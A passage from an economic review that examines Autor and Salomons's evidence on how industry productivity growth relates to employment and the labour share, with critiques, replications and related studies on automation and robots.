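| Mining | +0.29 | −2.45 | −1.22 |
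| Health and social work | −0.22 | +2.89 | +0.05 |
| Business services, including computing | −1.65 | +4.63 | +0.68 |

Across all 28 industries, each extra log point of annual TFP growth went with a labour share that fell 0.14 log points a year faster. Differences in TFP growth statistically account for about half the variation in employment trends but only a quarter of the variation in labour share trends. Electrical equipment, for example, had the fastest TFP growth of all, but its labour share hardly moved, while mining's labour share fell steeply with almost no TFP growth.

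### Why an industry's own TFP is a poor yardstick

A simple comparison of this kind can mislead because measured TFP growth depends on the labour share, which is the weight on hours, while capital gets the remaining weight. A change in the labour share therefore changes measured TFP growth even if technology does not change. If capital grows 3 percent and hours fall 2 percent, for example, each extra percentage point on the labour share adds 0.05 log points to measured TFP growth, which makes labour shares and TFP seem to rise together.

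Errors in value added distort the comparison in the opposite direction, and by more. Overstating an industry's value added by 2 percent adds about 2 log points to its measured TFP growth and takes about 2 log points off its measured labour share. In a regression, this error would look like evidence that technology reduces labour's share.

Autor and Salomons avoided both problems by replacing each industry's TFP growth with the average for the same industry in the other countries. For French chemicals in 1995, for example, they used the average 1995 TFP growth of the chemical industries in Germany, Japan, the United States and the other countries. A French accounting error cannot affect that average. The average also reflects advances that spread across rich countries, which are more likely to be technological than a change peculiar to France.

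Foreign TFP growth is a useful substitute for domestic TFP growth only if the same industry tends to advance at the same time in different countries. The working-paper version, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing* (2018), tests this. When an industry's TFP grew one log point faster elsewhere, it grew between 0.32 and 0.57 log points faster at home, depending on the controls. The relation is statistically strong, but with no controls, foreign TFP growth accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in domestic TFP growth.

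John Haltiwanger, an economist who commented on the paper for the journal that published it, doubts that the foreign average measures the technological frontier. In the 1990s, productivity in information technology grew far faster in the United States than in Europe. The method excludes this surge from the figure for the United States, where it happened, but includes it in the figure for every other country. Foreign productivity can also affect an industry through trade. If German carmakers become more efficient, French carmakers may lose sales and cut jobs without any change in their own technology.

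### The regression

For each industry i in country c and year t, Autor and Salomons estimated:

Δ ln Y(i,c,t) = constant + Σ b(k) × Δ ln TFP\*(i,c,t−k) + controls + error, with k running from 0 to 5

Y is the outcome, such as hours or the labour share, and Δ ln Y is its annual change in logs. TFP\* is the industry's average TFP in the other countries. The sum covers TFP growth in the current year and the previous five, because firms take time to adjust to new technology. The reported effect is the total of the coefficients b(0) to b(5), which measures how far the outcome has moved five years after a one-off rise in TFP.

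The controls remove other reasons why outcomes might change:

- A term for each country and a term for each year absorb national trends and shocks common to all countries.
- A time trend for each country lets its growth speed up or slow down over the decades.
- Terms for the peaks and troughs of each country's business cycle absorb booms and recessions.
- In most versions, a term for each of five broad sectors limits the comparison to similar industries, so that chemicals are set against cars and not against hospitals.

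The regression uses changes, so lasting differences between industries, such as the far lower labour share in oil refining than in education, do not affect the result. Autor and Salomons gave larger industries and larger countries more weight.

The estimates are for a rise in TFP of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, which here equals 2.58 log points. TFP grew by an average of 0.62 log points a year, so a rise of this size equals about four years of average growth.

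| Outcome | Effect without sector controls (log points) | Effect with sector controls (log points) | 95 percent range with sector controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −2.07 | −1.13 | −1.41 to −0.85 |
| Hours | −1.99 | −1.05 | −1.36 to −0.73 |
| Wage bill | −1.85 | −1.08 | −1.51 to −0.65 |
| Value added in current prices | −1.33 | −0.63 | −0.98 to −0.28 |
| Value added adjusted for prices | +0.64 | +1.21 | +0.43 to +2.00 |
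| Labour share | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.86 to −0.28 |

Autor and Salomons describe the effect on the labour share as a fall of about 0.55 percentage points, but they measure the share in logs, so the fall is about 0.57 percent of the share itself. An average labour share of about 67 percent would drop by 0.4 percentage points, to 66.6 percent.

Controlling for sector roughly halves the effects on employment and hours but barely changes the effect on the labour share. Much of the raw link between productivity and jobs therefore comes from the contrast between manufacturing, where productivity grew and jobs disappeared, and services, where the reverse happened. The link with the labour share also holds among similar industries, so it is harder to attribute to the shift towards services.

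All these effects are relative to other industries. Total hours worked grew in nearly every country and decade of the sample.

### How the labour share falls when hourly pay does not

In the more productive industry, price-adjusted value added rises by 1.21 log points while value added in current prices falls by 0.63, so the industry's prices must have fallen by about 1.84 log points relative to those of other industries. Customers get much of the benefit of higher productivity, but they do not buy enough extra output to keep the industry's hours from falling.

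Output per hour rises by 2.26 log points (1.21 plus 1.05). Hourly pay in money terms hardly changes relative to other industries, but the industry's product becomes cheaper, so an hour's pay buys about 1.8 log points more of it. This gain is smaller than the rise in output per hour, and the labour share falls by the difference, about 0.45. This differs a little from the direct estimate of 0.57 because Autor and Salomons weighted industries by hours in the wage bill regression and by value added in the other two.

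The wage bill in these industries falls by 1.08 log points and hours worked fall by 1.05, so relative hourly pay falls by only 0.03. Almost all of the fall in the wage bill therefore comes from fewer hours, and it is misleading to say that wages fall in these industries if "wages" is taken to mean hourly pay.

Average real hourly wages in the sample rose in every decade, but more slowly each time, by 2.5 log points a year in the 1970s, 1.7 in the 1980s, 1.3 in the 1990s and 1.1 from 2000 to 2007. Of the five broad sectors, manufacturing had the fastest wage growth, at 2.2 log points a year, and by far the fastest TFP growth.

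Steady relative pay is to be expected if workers can move between industries. A chemical plant has to pay an electrician about what a hospital or a builder would pay, however productive the plant becomes. For the same reason, comparing industries is a poor test of how technology affects wages in general. If automation in some industries raised or lowered electricians' pay everywhere, the year and country terms would absorb the change and the estimate would still be close to zero. Average pay also depends on who is employed, so it rises if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs first, even if nobody gets a raise.

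### How well the estimates hold up

Autor and Salomons repeated the analysis in several ways. All the rows below use the same controls, including a separate term for each country in each year, except the 2000–15 version, which has no sector controls.

| Version | Labour share (log points) | Hours (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample, 1970–2007 | −0.54 | −1.03 |
| All countries weighted equally | −0.43 | −1.00 |
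| Current-year TFP growth left out | −0.42 | −0.99 |
| Employees only | −0.53 | −1.06 |
| Negative TFP growth set to zero | −0.69 | −0.96 |
| Five-year changes instead of annual ones | −0.35 | −0.64 |
| Newer data for 12 countries, 2000–15 | −0.63 | −0.94 |

The result for employees alone is reassuring, because the pay of the self-employed is the least reliable part of any labour share. The results for five-year changes matter more. Richard Rogerson, the other economist who commented on the paper, argues that annual data mix lasting effects with short-run disturbances, and he would have preferred ten-year changes. The estimated effect on the labour share is about a third smaller with five-year changes than with annual ones, so some of the main estimate may be short-run noise.

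The estimate for 2000–15 agrees with the main result but could not have established it alone, because its 95 percent range, −1.35 to +0.09, includes zero. In these newer data, value added in current prices did not fall in industries with rising TFP (the estimate is +0.07), whereas it fell clearly in the longer sample.

Haltiwanger ran a simpler check on employment using only American data, comparing successive business-cycle peaks between 1972 and 2007. Employment grew 0.21 log points more slowly for each extra log point of TFP growth, the same direction as in the 19 countries. He also cites a conflicting result from 2016, when Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr found that employment rose in industries whose TFP had grown the year before.

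Patents offer a test that does not depend on TFP. Autor and Salomons counted US patents by industry and year, using foreign inventors' patents to represent innovation in the United States and American inventors' patents for the other countries. Where patenting was one standard deviation higher (about 13 times as many patents), annual TFP growth was about 0.6 log points faster and the labour share fell by 0.2 to 0.3 log points.

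This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The estimates for the labour share are only borderline statistically significant, and those for hours are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With controls for years and business cycles, the wage bill does not fall (+0.04), while value added in current prices falls by 0.13, which together would imply a slightly higher labour share. The different weights may explain why this contradicts the labour share estimates, but the test provides limited evidence because it in effect compares only two places, the United States and everywhere else.

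### A link that appears after the 1970s

When Autor and Salomons split the sample by period, they found no sign that TFP growth lowered labour shares in the 1970s. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise is +0.29 log points for that decade, with a 95 percent range of −0.37 to +0.95. For 1980 to 2007 it is −0.42, with a range of −0.71 to −0.14. The estimated effects on hours are +0.07 for the 1970s and −1.11 for 1980 to 2007.

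No country's data series starts before 1970, so Autor and Salomons could include only two lags for the 1970s. In the working paper, they also estimated each decade separately, relating outcomes to TFP growth over the preceding five years.

| Decade | Effect on the labour share (log points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.22 | −0.80 to +0.37 |
| 1980s | −0.37 | −0.68 to −0.05 |
| 1990s | −0.46 | −0.76 to −0.15 |
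| 2000s | −0.40 | −0.72 to −0.07 |

This method does not rule out that the 1970s were much like the later decades. It is safer to conclude that the link is well established from the 1980s on, but that nobody has shown it for the 1970s. The link also did not grow stronger after 2000, when labour shares in the sample fell fastest.

Autor and Salomons suggest that technology changed around 1980 and began to displace labour more. Rogerson reasons similarly that labour shares used to be stable, so if TFP growth now lowers them, the kind of progress behind it must have changed. He therefore thinks a study of this question should distinguish between kinds of progress, which is not possible with TFP alone.

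In another draft, *Is automation labor-displacing* (2018), Autor and Salomons say the effect is stronger in later decades largely because wages respond less. The published estimates offer little support for this. Subtracting the effect on hours from the effect on the wage bill gives a rise in relative hourly pay of 0.17 log points for the 1970s and 0.10 for the later period. The difference is far smaller than the margins of error.

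### What else can raise TFP

TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, so the figure alone does not show why productivity rose. In the published discussion of the paper, the economist Martin Baily said that much of the productivity growth he had studied came from scale and organisation. In retail, large chain stores replaced small family shops. Car companies with similar equipment raised their productivity mostly by organising production better.

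Autor and Salomons acknowledge that they cannot separate automation from other sources of total factor productivity (TFP) growth, so the word "automation" in their title is too specific for what they measure. Their estimate is an average over every kind of progress. If automation produced half of TFP growth and the other half left labour shares unchanged, the effect of automation per unit of TFP growth would be twice the estimate. The estimate also doesn't separate the effects of robots, software and AI.

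Measured TFP also falls in 36 percent of the annual observations, and Haltiwanger found that 45 percent of the industries in the American data had negative average TFP growth over the whole period. Industries rarely lose technical knowledge, so these declines must have other causes. Robert Gordon, another participant in the discussion, gave the example of a university that puts up expensive buildings but teaches the same number of students. Katharine Abraham instead stressed measurement, because nobody has a good way to measure the output of health care.

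Errors in measuring TFP affect the raw comparison most. In business services, TFP fell and the labour share rose, which fits the pattern of the labour share falling where productivity rises. But the fall in TFP may only mean that statisticians struggle to measure what consultants and programmers produce. The sector controls help because they remove differences in trend between sectors, such as manufacturing and business services.

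Another difficulty is timing. Haltiwanger cites evidence that a wave of innovation brings in many new firms that experiment, which at first lowers an industry's productivity. TFP rises only years later, when the successful firms have grown and the others have closed. Jobs may disappear at either stage, so a regression that measures changes only from when TFP rises can miss some of the effect.

The most serious objection concerns events that raise TFP and lower the labour share at the same time. Using other countries' TFP removes national accidents, but it does not remove changes that struck the same industry in many countries at once:

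- Import competition may close the least productive factories, which raises an industry's average TFP, and push the survivors to offshore labour-intensive work, which lowers its labour share. Rogerson names trade as a force likely to vary by country, industry and year. It was also the explanation that fitted best when Elsby and colleagues compared American industries.
- Governments in many rich countries privatised their telephone companies in the 1980s and 1990s. New owners who cut surplus staff would raise TFP and lower the labour share with the same equipment.
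- Market power can affect both variables, as Robert Hall pointed out in the discussion, and markups can also bias TFP itself.

Rogerson concludes that the estimates are correlations, which can help judge which explanations are plausible but can't measure what technology causes. This seems right about the exact size of the effects, but it weakens the basic finding less, because the estimated effect on the labour share barely changes when Autor and Salomons control for every shock that hits a whole country in a given year.

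The industry figures also don't measure changes within individual firms. An industry's labour share falls if every firm automates, but also if business moves to firms that already used little labour.

### Other studies and newer data

Other industry studies agree on the direction. An OECD working paper, *Capital's Grabbing Hand*, covers 20 business industries in 25 countries for up to 28 years. It attributes as much as 80 percent of the fall in labour shares within industries to TFP growth and capital deepening (a rise in capital per hour worked), but does not separate the two contributions in that figure. The paper also finds that privatisation, international competition and offshoring played a role, and these are among the events that could distort Autor and Salomons's estimates. *Bargain your share* (2023), which extends the question to formerly communist economies, also finds that labour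 shares are lower where TFP is higher.

The closest replication is by Sharmista Lakkineni (2025), in *Innovations and Work*, a refereed student journal at Bocconi University. She applied the same method to 27 industries in 12 countries from 1995 to 2020, but used seven lags instead of five because the effects took longer to level off in her data. The lags use up the early years, so her outcomes start in about 2003 and overlap with the original study for only a few years.

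| Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in TFP (log points) | Autor and Salomons, 1970–2007 | Lakkineni, 1995–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | −0.57 | −1.01 |
| Hours | −1.05 | −0.48 |
| Employment | −1.13 | −0.71 |
| Wage bill | −1.08 | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Value added in current prices | −0.63 | +0.73 |
| Value added adjusted for prices | +1.21 | +2.10 |

Lakkineni's figures for the wage bill and value added come from estimates that also control for productivity in supplier and customer industries. A standard deviation of TFP growth may differ in size between the two samples, so the signs and proportions are more informative than the absolute numbers.

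In both studies, the labour share falls in industries whose productivity rises. In the older data, these industries' revenue fell relative to that of other industries, and their wage bills fell even more. In the newer data, their revenue rose while their wage bills hardly changed, so the labour share still fell, even though workers lost fewer hours than before.

European data support the finding that the relationship between productivity growth and value added has changed sign. Nikolov, Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-Tech Europe*, found that the sectors whose share of the EU economy is growing are generally those with higher and accelerating TFP growth. Between 1970 and 2007, the share of such industries tended to shrink.

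One possible reason is that customers now respond more to lower prices. In the older data, a relative price fall of 1.84 log points went with a 1.21 log point rise in output, whereas in Lakkineni's data a fall of 1.37 log points went with a rise of 2.10. Another possible reason is that leading firms have kept more of the gains as profit. Accounting may also play a part, because the newer releases of EU KLEMS follow an international standard that counts research as investment, which raises value added and lowers labour shares in research-heavy industries.

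Lakkineni suggests that recent technologies such as AI and advanced robots may be less favourable to labour than older ones were. Her estimates cannot test this, because TFP does not separate the effects of those technologies from everything else it captures. The estimates are also somewhat fragile. When she sets negative TFP growth to zero, the effect on the labour share shrinks to −0.66 and is no longer statistically significant, whereas the same change strengthened Autor and Salomons' result.

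No single consistent series covers the whole period since 1970. The newest release listed on the University of Groningen's *EU KLEMS* page runs from 1995 to 2020, so it cannot directly extend the older series, and it ends before businesses began to adopt generative AI.

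## From industries to the whole economy

When an industry's total factor productivity (TFP) rises, its hours and labour share fall relative to those of other industries. The national totals could still rise or fall, because a comparison between industries measures only the difference between them. Suppose hours in an industry with rising TFP grow 2 percentage points more slowly than elsewhere. Its hours may have fallen 2 percent while hours in other industries did not change, or they may have grown 1 percent while the others grew 3 percent. The regression's country and year terms absorb any gain or loss that productivity growth spreads across the whole economy.

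In his published comment on Autor and Salomons, Richard Rogerson describes a simple economy in which the industry result carries no information about total hours. Let ρ be the elasticity of substitution between the products of different industries. For any two industries:

difference in hours growth = (ρ − 1) × difference in TFP growth

If ρ is 0.5, an industry whose TFP grows 2 log points faster than another's loses 1 log point of hours relative to it. Total hours depend instead on how households weigh income against free time. If higher pay makes work more attractive by exactly as much as higher income makes it less necessary, productivity does not affect total hours.

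Hours of work lost in one industry can reappear in another, as when a worker leaves a chemical plant and takes a job in a hospital. But a fall in the chemical industry's labour share lowers the national share unless labour shares rise in other industries or business moves to industries where they are higher.

### Changes within and between industries

The national labour share is an average of industry labour shares, weighted by each industry's part of total value added. Its change therefore splits exactly into two sums:

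change in national share = Σ (average weight × change in industry's labour share) + Σ (average labour share × change in industry's weight)

The first sum is the within-industry change and the second is the between-industry change. The averages are over the start and end of the period. Take an economy with two industries:

| | Manufacturing | Services | National labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 40% | 60% | |
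| Labour share at the start | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Weight at the end | 30% | 70% | |
| Labour share at the end | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Within-industry term (points) | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Between-industry term (points) | −6.5 | +6.0 | −0.5 |

Of the 4-point fall, 3.5 points come from the lower labour share in manufacturing and 0.5 points from the move to services. In the between-industry row, only the total is meaningful, because the −6.5 and +6.0 mostly reflect manufacturing shrinking and services growing.

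The split also depends on where statisticians draw the line between industries. Suppose a factory with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 outsources its cleaning, which is worth 10, all of it wages. The factory's labour share drops to 55.6 percent and the cleaning industry grows. Nobody's pay has changed, but the split now shows a within-industry fall and a between-industry gain that cancel out.

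Autor and Salomons applied the split to the log of the labour share in their 19 countries. The table shows annual changes in log points, with more weight given to larger countries.

| Period | Total | Within industries | Between industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | +0.51 | +0.70 | −0.19 |
| 1980s | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| 1990s | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| 2000–07 | −0.86 | −0.44 | −0.42 |

Changes within industries account for 51 to 72 percent of the fall in each period after 1980. The steep drop after 2000 occurred largely in big economies. The labour share fell 1.46 log points a year in the United States and 1.52 in Germany, but it rose in eight of the 19 countries. With all countries weighted equally, the labour share fell fastest in the 1990s, by 0.75 log points a year, and by only 0.13 a year after 2000.

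### How one industry's productivity reaches the others

To get from industry estimates to national totals, Autor and Salomons added the effects that an industry's productivity has outside the industry itself.

- **Suppliers.** When steel becomes cheaper to make, carmakers can expand. Autor and Salomons used input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate TFP growth among each industry's suppliers. A rise of one standard deviation goes with 0.97 log points more employment in the industries that buy from them. (The paper's text says 97 log points, but its table gives 0.97.)
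- **Customers.** More productive carmakers may buy more steel or less. The estimated effects on steelmakers' employment and labour share are small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- **Final demand.** Higher productivity raises the country's real income, and people spend it on everything. When real value added in the rest of the economy rises by 1 log point, an industry's employment rises by about 0.63.
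- **Industry mix.** Industries with fast TFP growth shrink as a part of total value added in current prices, which changes the weights in the national labour share.

They then multiplied each estimate by actual productivity growth. TFP grew by an average of 0.62 log points a year, or 0.24 of a standard deviation. TFP growth of one standard deviation lowers an industry's own labour share by 0.58 log points, so the direct effect is about −0.14 log points a year. The table gives all the results for 1970–2007, in log points a year.

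| Channel | Employment | Hours | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the industry itself | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Suppliers | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.01 |
| Customers | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Final demand | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.015 |
| Industry mix | n/a | n/a | −0.046 |
| Net effect | +0.48 | +0.54 | −0.27 |

Over 37 years, productivity growth would thus have raised total employment by about 18 log points and lowered the labour share by about 10 log points. From a starting level of 67 percent, the labour share would have fallen by about 6 percentage points, including 5.5 points from falls within industries.

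The jobs came largely from industries that supply many others, such as telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport. When suppliers become more productive, hours in the customer industry rise by an estimated 1.03 log points but its wage bill rises by only 0.20. Oddly, this implies that hourly pay there falls by about 0.8 log points relative to other industries. The new jobs may pay less than the existing ones, or the wage bill estimate, which has a wide margin of error, may be too low.

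Autor and Salomons conclude that other industries make up for the lost jobs but not for the lost labour share. The conclusion about the labour share is less certain than the table suggests, because its totals have no margins of error. The standard errors of the underlying estimates imply 95 percent ranges of roughly −0.22 to −0.06 for the direct effect on the labour share, −0.2 to +0.2 for suppliers and −0.25 to +0.13 for customers. They found no offsetting gain, but the data do not rule out one large enough to cancel the direct loss. The direct effect alone, which is the best measured, lowers the labour share by about 3.4 percentage points over the 37 years.

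### What the totals assume

Rogerson's main objection is that the method brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Economists turn to industry data because they cannot separate the effect of productivity on a whole country from everything else that happened there. To get from industry results to the whole economy, they need to know how productivity in one industry affects all the others, but comparing industries with each other removes that effect from the estimates.

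To estimate the effect of final demand, Autor and Salomons related each industry's employment to growth in the rest of the economy, without the country and year terms they used elsewhere. If more women enter paid work, employment and output both rise, and the estimate attributes the extra employment to the extra output. In the discussion, Salomons replied that a separate term for each country in each year would absorb the variation they needed, and Autor conceded that the method might not be perfect. The problem matters most for employment, where final demand contributes 0.30 of the net 0.48, compared with almost nothing for the labour share.

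A related weakness is that the calculation treats relative effects as absolute ones. When an industry's TFP grows by one standard deviation, its real value added rises by 1.24 log points relative to other industries. Autor and Salomons add this rise to national output as if output in the other industries had not changed. If those industries lost customers or workers to the one with the TFP growth, the national gain was smaller.

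Rogerson was also troubled that a 1 percent rise in value added in the rest of the economy appears to raise each industry's value added by less than 1 percent, which cannot hold for all industries at once. But the estimated rise is 0.91 percent, with a margin of error that includes 1 percent, which weakens the objection.

Martin Baily argued that total employment depends mainly on how many people want to work, not on TFP. Autor answered that productivity and total employment should then be unrelated, which he said largely matched the paper's results. That reply is hard to reconcile with a published gain of 18 log points. Valerie Ramey, another participant, pointed to several studies of national data in which higher productivity reduced hours, and suggested using the same models to study the labour share. These models would at least avoid adding up industries.

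Both discussants also criticised the supplier channel. An industry's TFP can be measured using its value added or its gross output, which includes the materials and services it buys. Rogerson argues that the value-added version, which Autor and Salomons used, already contains the effects of progress among suppliers. If so, the division between direct and supplier effects is unreliable, though the total may still be reliable.

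As a check, Autor and Salomons compared each industry's predicted contribution to total employment growth with its actual contribution. The direct effect alone accounts for 34 percent of the variation, adding suppliers and customers raises this to 45 percent, and adding final demand raises it to 61 percent. Some of the last increase is automatic, because the final demand term is proportional to an industry's size and large industries tend to contribute more jobs. The actual differences between industries were about 2.7 times as large as the predicted ones.

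### Predicted and actual change by decade

The national labour share did not follow productivity growth over time. The table compares the actual change with two predictions by Autor and Salomons, all in log points a year. The first assumes that TFP has the same effect throughout. The second allows the effect to differ between the 1970s and later years, and includes only the direct and industry-mix channels.

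| Period | TFP growth | Actual change in labour share | Prediction, same effect throughout | Prediction, separate effect for the 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 0.44 | +0.51 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| 1980s | 0.99 | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| 1990s | 0.60 | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2000–07 | 0.36 | −0.86 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The first prediction adds up to a fall of about 10 log points over the whole period, close to the actual 8, but only because two errors happen to largely offset each other. The model predicts a fall in the 1970s, when the labour share rose, and far too small a fall after 2000.

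The first prediction accounts for about 55 percent of the fall from 1980 on, and the second for about a third. Either could fairly be called substantial. For 2000–07 alone, the figures are 27 and 17 percent.

The predictions fail after 2000 because most of the predicted fall is the direct effect, which is a fixed number times TFP growth, and TFP growth slowed just as the labour share began to drop faster. A shift in TFP growth towards industries where it lowers the labour share more would not explain the gap, since the predictions already use each industry's actual TFP growth in each decade. A change in the kind of technology could explain the turn around 1980, but the estimated effect of a given amount of TFP growth was no larger after 2000 than before. Autor and Salomons leave the acceleration unexplained. Because it was concentrated in the United States and Germany, causes specific to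 those countries deserve at least as much attention as a technology that all 19 countries shared.

### Real estate

Nearly half of the fall after 2000 came from the changing mix of industries, and most of that from real estate. Real estate makes up 11 percent of value added in the sample and pays very little of it to workers, so its growth lowers the national labour share. When Autor and Salomons leave it out, the fall after 2000 shrinks by about a quarter, from 0.86 to 0.64 log points a year, and changes within industries account for at least 90 percent of the total in every decade. Even without real estate, the labour share fell more than twice as fast after 2000 as in the 1990s, so the industry does not explain why the fall sped up.

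Real estate has a larger role in the predicted effect of technology. It contributes −0.086 log points a year to the industry-mix channel, whose total is −0.046, so the other 27 industries together contribute +0.040. Real estate's predicted contribution is negative because its measured TFP fell by 0.66 log points a year, and industries with falling TFP tend to grow as a share of value added. But Autor and Salomons write that technology is unlikely to be behind the sector's growth in the 2000s, so it makes little sense to count that growth as an effect of technology on the labour share.

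Using logs makes the problem worse. In the United States, wages make up about a fifth of real estate income. If one percentage point of value added moves there from an industry with a labour share of 70 percent, a national labour share of 65 percent falls by half a point, or 0.8 log points. Autor and Salomons average the logs of the industry shares, and that average falls by 1.25 log points. They report that the historical split looks similar without logs, but the predicted −0.046 is probably too large.

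### The long move from factories to services

Economists have studied uneven productivity growth since the 1960s, mostly to explain why employment moves to services. In a 1967 model, William Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant one, where it does not. Suppose productivity doubles in car factories and doesn't change in hospitals. Hospitals must still match factory pay to keep their staff, so the price of a hospital stay doubles relative to the price of a car. If people keep buying cars and hospital stays in the same proportions, workers move from factories to hospitals, and the economy's growth slows. Economists call this process the cost disease.

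In Baumol's model the labour share stays constant. The move to services can change it only if workers receive a different share of value added in services than in manufacturing, and estimates for the United States differ on whether that share is higher or lower in services.

Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke (2014), in *Capital-Labor Substitution, Structural Change and the Labor Income Share*, found that the shift from manufacturing to services lowered the labour share slightly. They divided labour compensation by the sum of labour compensation and the value of capital services, and accounted for the inputs that each sector buys from the other. In 1960 the labour share was 4.3 percentage points higher in manufacturing than in services. Manufacturing's share of value added fell by almost 25 points between 1960 and 2005, which would have lowered the national labour share by about 1.1 points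 (0.25 × 4.3). The actual fall was about 4.5 points, so the shift explains less than a quarter of it. In only four of 16 other rich countries, where the measure is employees' pay divided by value added, could the shift explain more than a quarter of the change.

By contrast, Mendieta-Muñoz, Rada and von Arnim (2019), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share Across Sectors*, found that the move to services softened the fall in the labour share in recent decades. They studied 14 private sectors from 1948 to 2017, excluding real estate, and assumed that labour's share of self-employment income is the same as its share of corporate income. On this measure, the labour share rose 8.8 percent up to 1979 and then fell 6.6 percent. Education and health grew from about 3 percent of employment in 1948 to more than 15 percent, and after 1979 labour received an average of 93 percent of the value added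 in these services.

Real estate probably explains much of the disagreement, since including it makes services look far less labour-intensive. Timing also matters, because the loss of factory jobs lowered the national labour share before 1979, when manufacturing's share was above the average, but began to raise it once manufacturing's share had fallen far enough. In both studies, however, the national fall came mainly from declines within sectors.

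Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues explain the fall in the labour share within sectors much as Lawrence did for the whole economy: the elasticity of substitution is below one, and effective labour grew faster than effective capital. They estimate the elasticity at 0.78 in manufacturing and 0.57 in services. In their model, the efficiency of labour grew faster than the efficiency of capital by about 9 percentage points a year in manufacturing and 7 in services, which outweighed the growth of capital per worker. Workers in the model move to services mainly because productivity growth differs between sectors, while changes in tastes as people grow richer hardly matter.

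The model reproduces the American trends well, but eight parameters were chosen to match eight features of the data, so the fit is a weak test of the model. One of the resulting values, a 5.9 percent annual fall in the efficiency of capital in services, is hard to believe because it means that a given stock of computers and buildings would lose half its usefulness every twelve years, on top of ordinary wear.

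Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues instead emphasize pay. Manufacturing supplied 46 percent of the productivity component in their national figures before 1979 and 44 percent after, but its share of the pay component halved from 40 to 20 percent. They suggest that workers who lost factory jobs crowded into low-paid services, and that this cheap labour weakened the bargaining position of those who kept their factory jobs. In Baumol's model, by contrast, pay in the two sectors rises together.

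Their figures do not establish this. They adjust pay for the general price level but measure productivity in each sector's own products, and manufactured goods became cheaper relative to everything else. If output per hour in a factory doubles while the relative price of its product halves, real pay can stay the same without any fall in the factory's labour share. Baumol's model therefore also predicts a gap between pay and productivity in manufacturing. It does not predict the fall in manufacturing's labour share, which has to be explained by what changed inside the factories.

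## Evidence from robots, software, patents and AI

Autor and Salomons could not separate automation from everything else that raises total factor productivity (TFP). Other economists have tried to measure automation itself by inferring it from industry accounts, counting robots, matching patents to jobs or recording which firms buy machines. Most of them find that automation lowers the labour share of the industries and firms that use it. There are only a few estimates for AI, and the pandemic makes the recent ones hard to interpret.

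### Displacement and reinstatement in American industries

Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry accounts from 1947 to 2017 to estimate how fast people lost tasks to machines and gained new ones. They began with each industry's labour share and removed the part of its change that came from shifts in the relative price of labour and capital. They call what remains the change in task content:

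change in task content = change in labour share − price effect

price effect = (1 − σ) × capital share × (growth in pay relative to the cost of capital − growth in labour's efficiency relative to capital's)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, set at 0.8. Suppose an industry's capital share is 40 percent, its pay grows 3 percent faster than the cost of capital, and the efficiency of its labour grows 1.5 percent faster than that of its capital. The price effect is then (1 − 0.8) × 0.4 × (3 − 1.5) = 0.12 percent. Because this effect raises the labour share, a 0.5 percent fall in the share would mean that task content fell 0.62 percent.

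They averaged these changes over five years, counting a fall in an industry's task content as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. The table gives the effects on the national wage bill per person, in percent a year.

| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Net change in task content | −0.01 | −0.35 |

The net loss after 1987 added up to about 10 percent over 30 years. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at about 1.1 percent a year.

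*How Automation Is Cutting Into Workers' Share of Economic Output* (Colvin, 2019) quotes Acemoglu as saying that automation got "a little faster" while the introduction of new tasks became "very, very slow". The estimates suggest that displacement changed proportionally more than reinstatement, since displacement rose by nearly half and reinstatement fell by a quarter. Slower productivity growth held back total pay more than either of these changes. Growth in the wage bill per person slowed from 2.5 to 1.3 percent a year, and productivity accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of that slowdown.

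The net figure is more reliable than its split into displacement and reinstatement. If machines take over 3 percent of an industry's tasks in five years while new tasks add 2 percent, the method records displacement of 1 percent and no reinstatement. Both effects are therefore probably larger than the table shows.

A deeper weakness is that the measure also counts other causes of a fall in an industry's labour share, such as offshoring or higher markups, as displacement. This is because the price effect is small, so the change in task content is nearly the same as the change in the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their measure against other data and found that task content fell more in industries with many robots and routine jobs, and rose more in industries with many new job titles. This supports their interpretation but does not confirm the size of the effects.

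In a 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo asked which workers bore the losses. They estimated how much of each industry's fall in labour share was associated with its use of robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software, and assigned that loss to workers in its routine jobs. Groups of workers that lost more tasks this way had much weaker wage growth, and this relation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Like the estimates for 500 groups of workers, this result concerns relative wages, not the average wage.

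### Robots

Robots are the easiest form of automation to count, because the International Federation of Robotics collects figures by country and industry. The federation counts only machines that are automatically controlled, reprogrammable for several purposes and able to move along at least three axes. *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share* (Jeong, Baek and Peri, 2024) gives the example of a milling machine that does not qualify. Robot counts therefore leave out most factory machinery and all office software.

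Three studies have shaped the debate:

- Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007.
- Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States from 1990 to 2007. They measured each area's exposure by combining its initial mix of industries with the number of robots that each industry installed, and used European installations to isolate advances in robotics from American events.
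- Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner (2021) applied a similar method to German regions from 1994 to 2014, and also followed individual workers.

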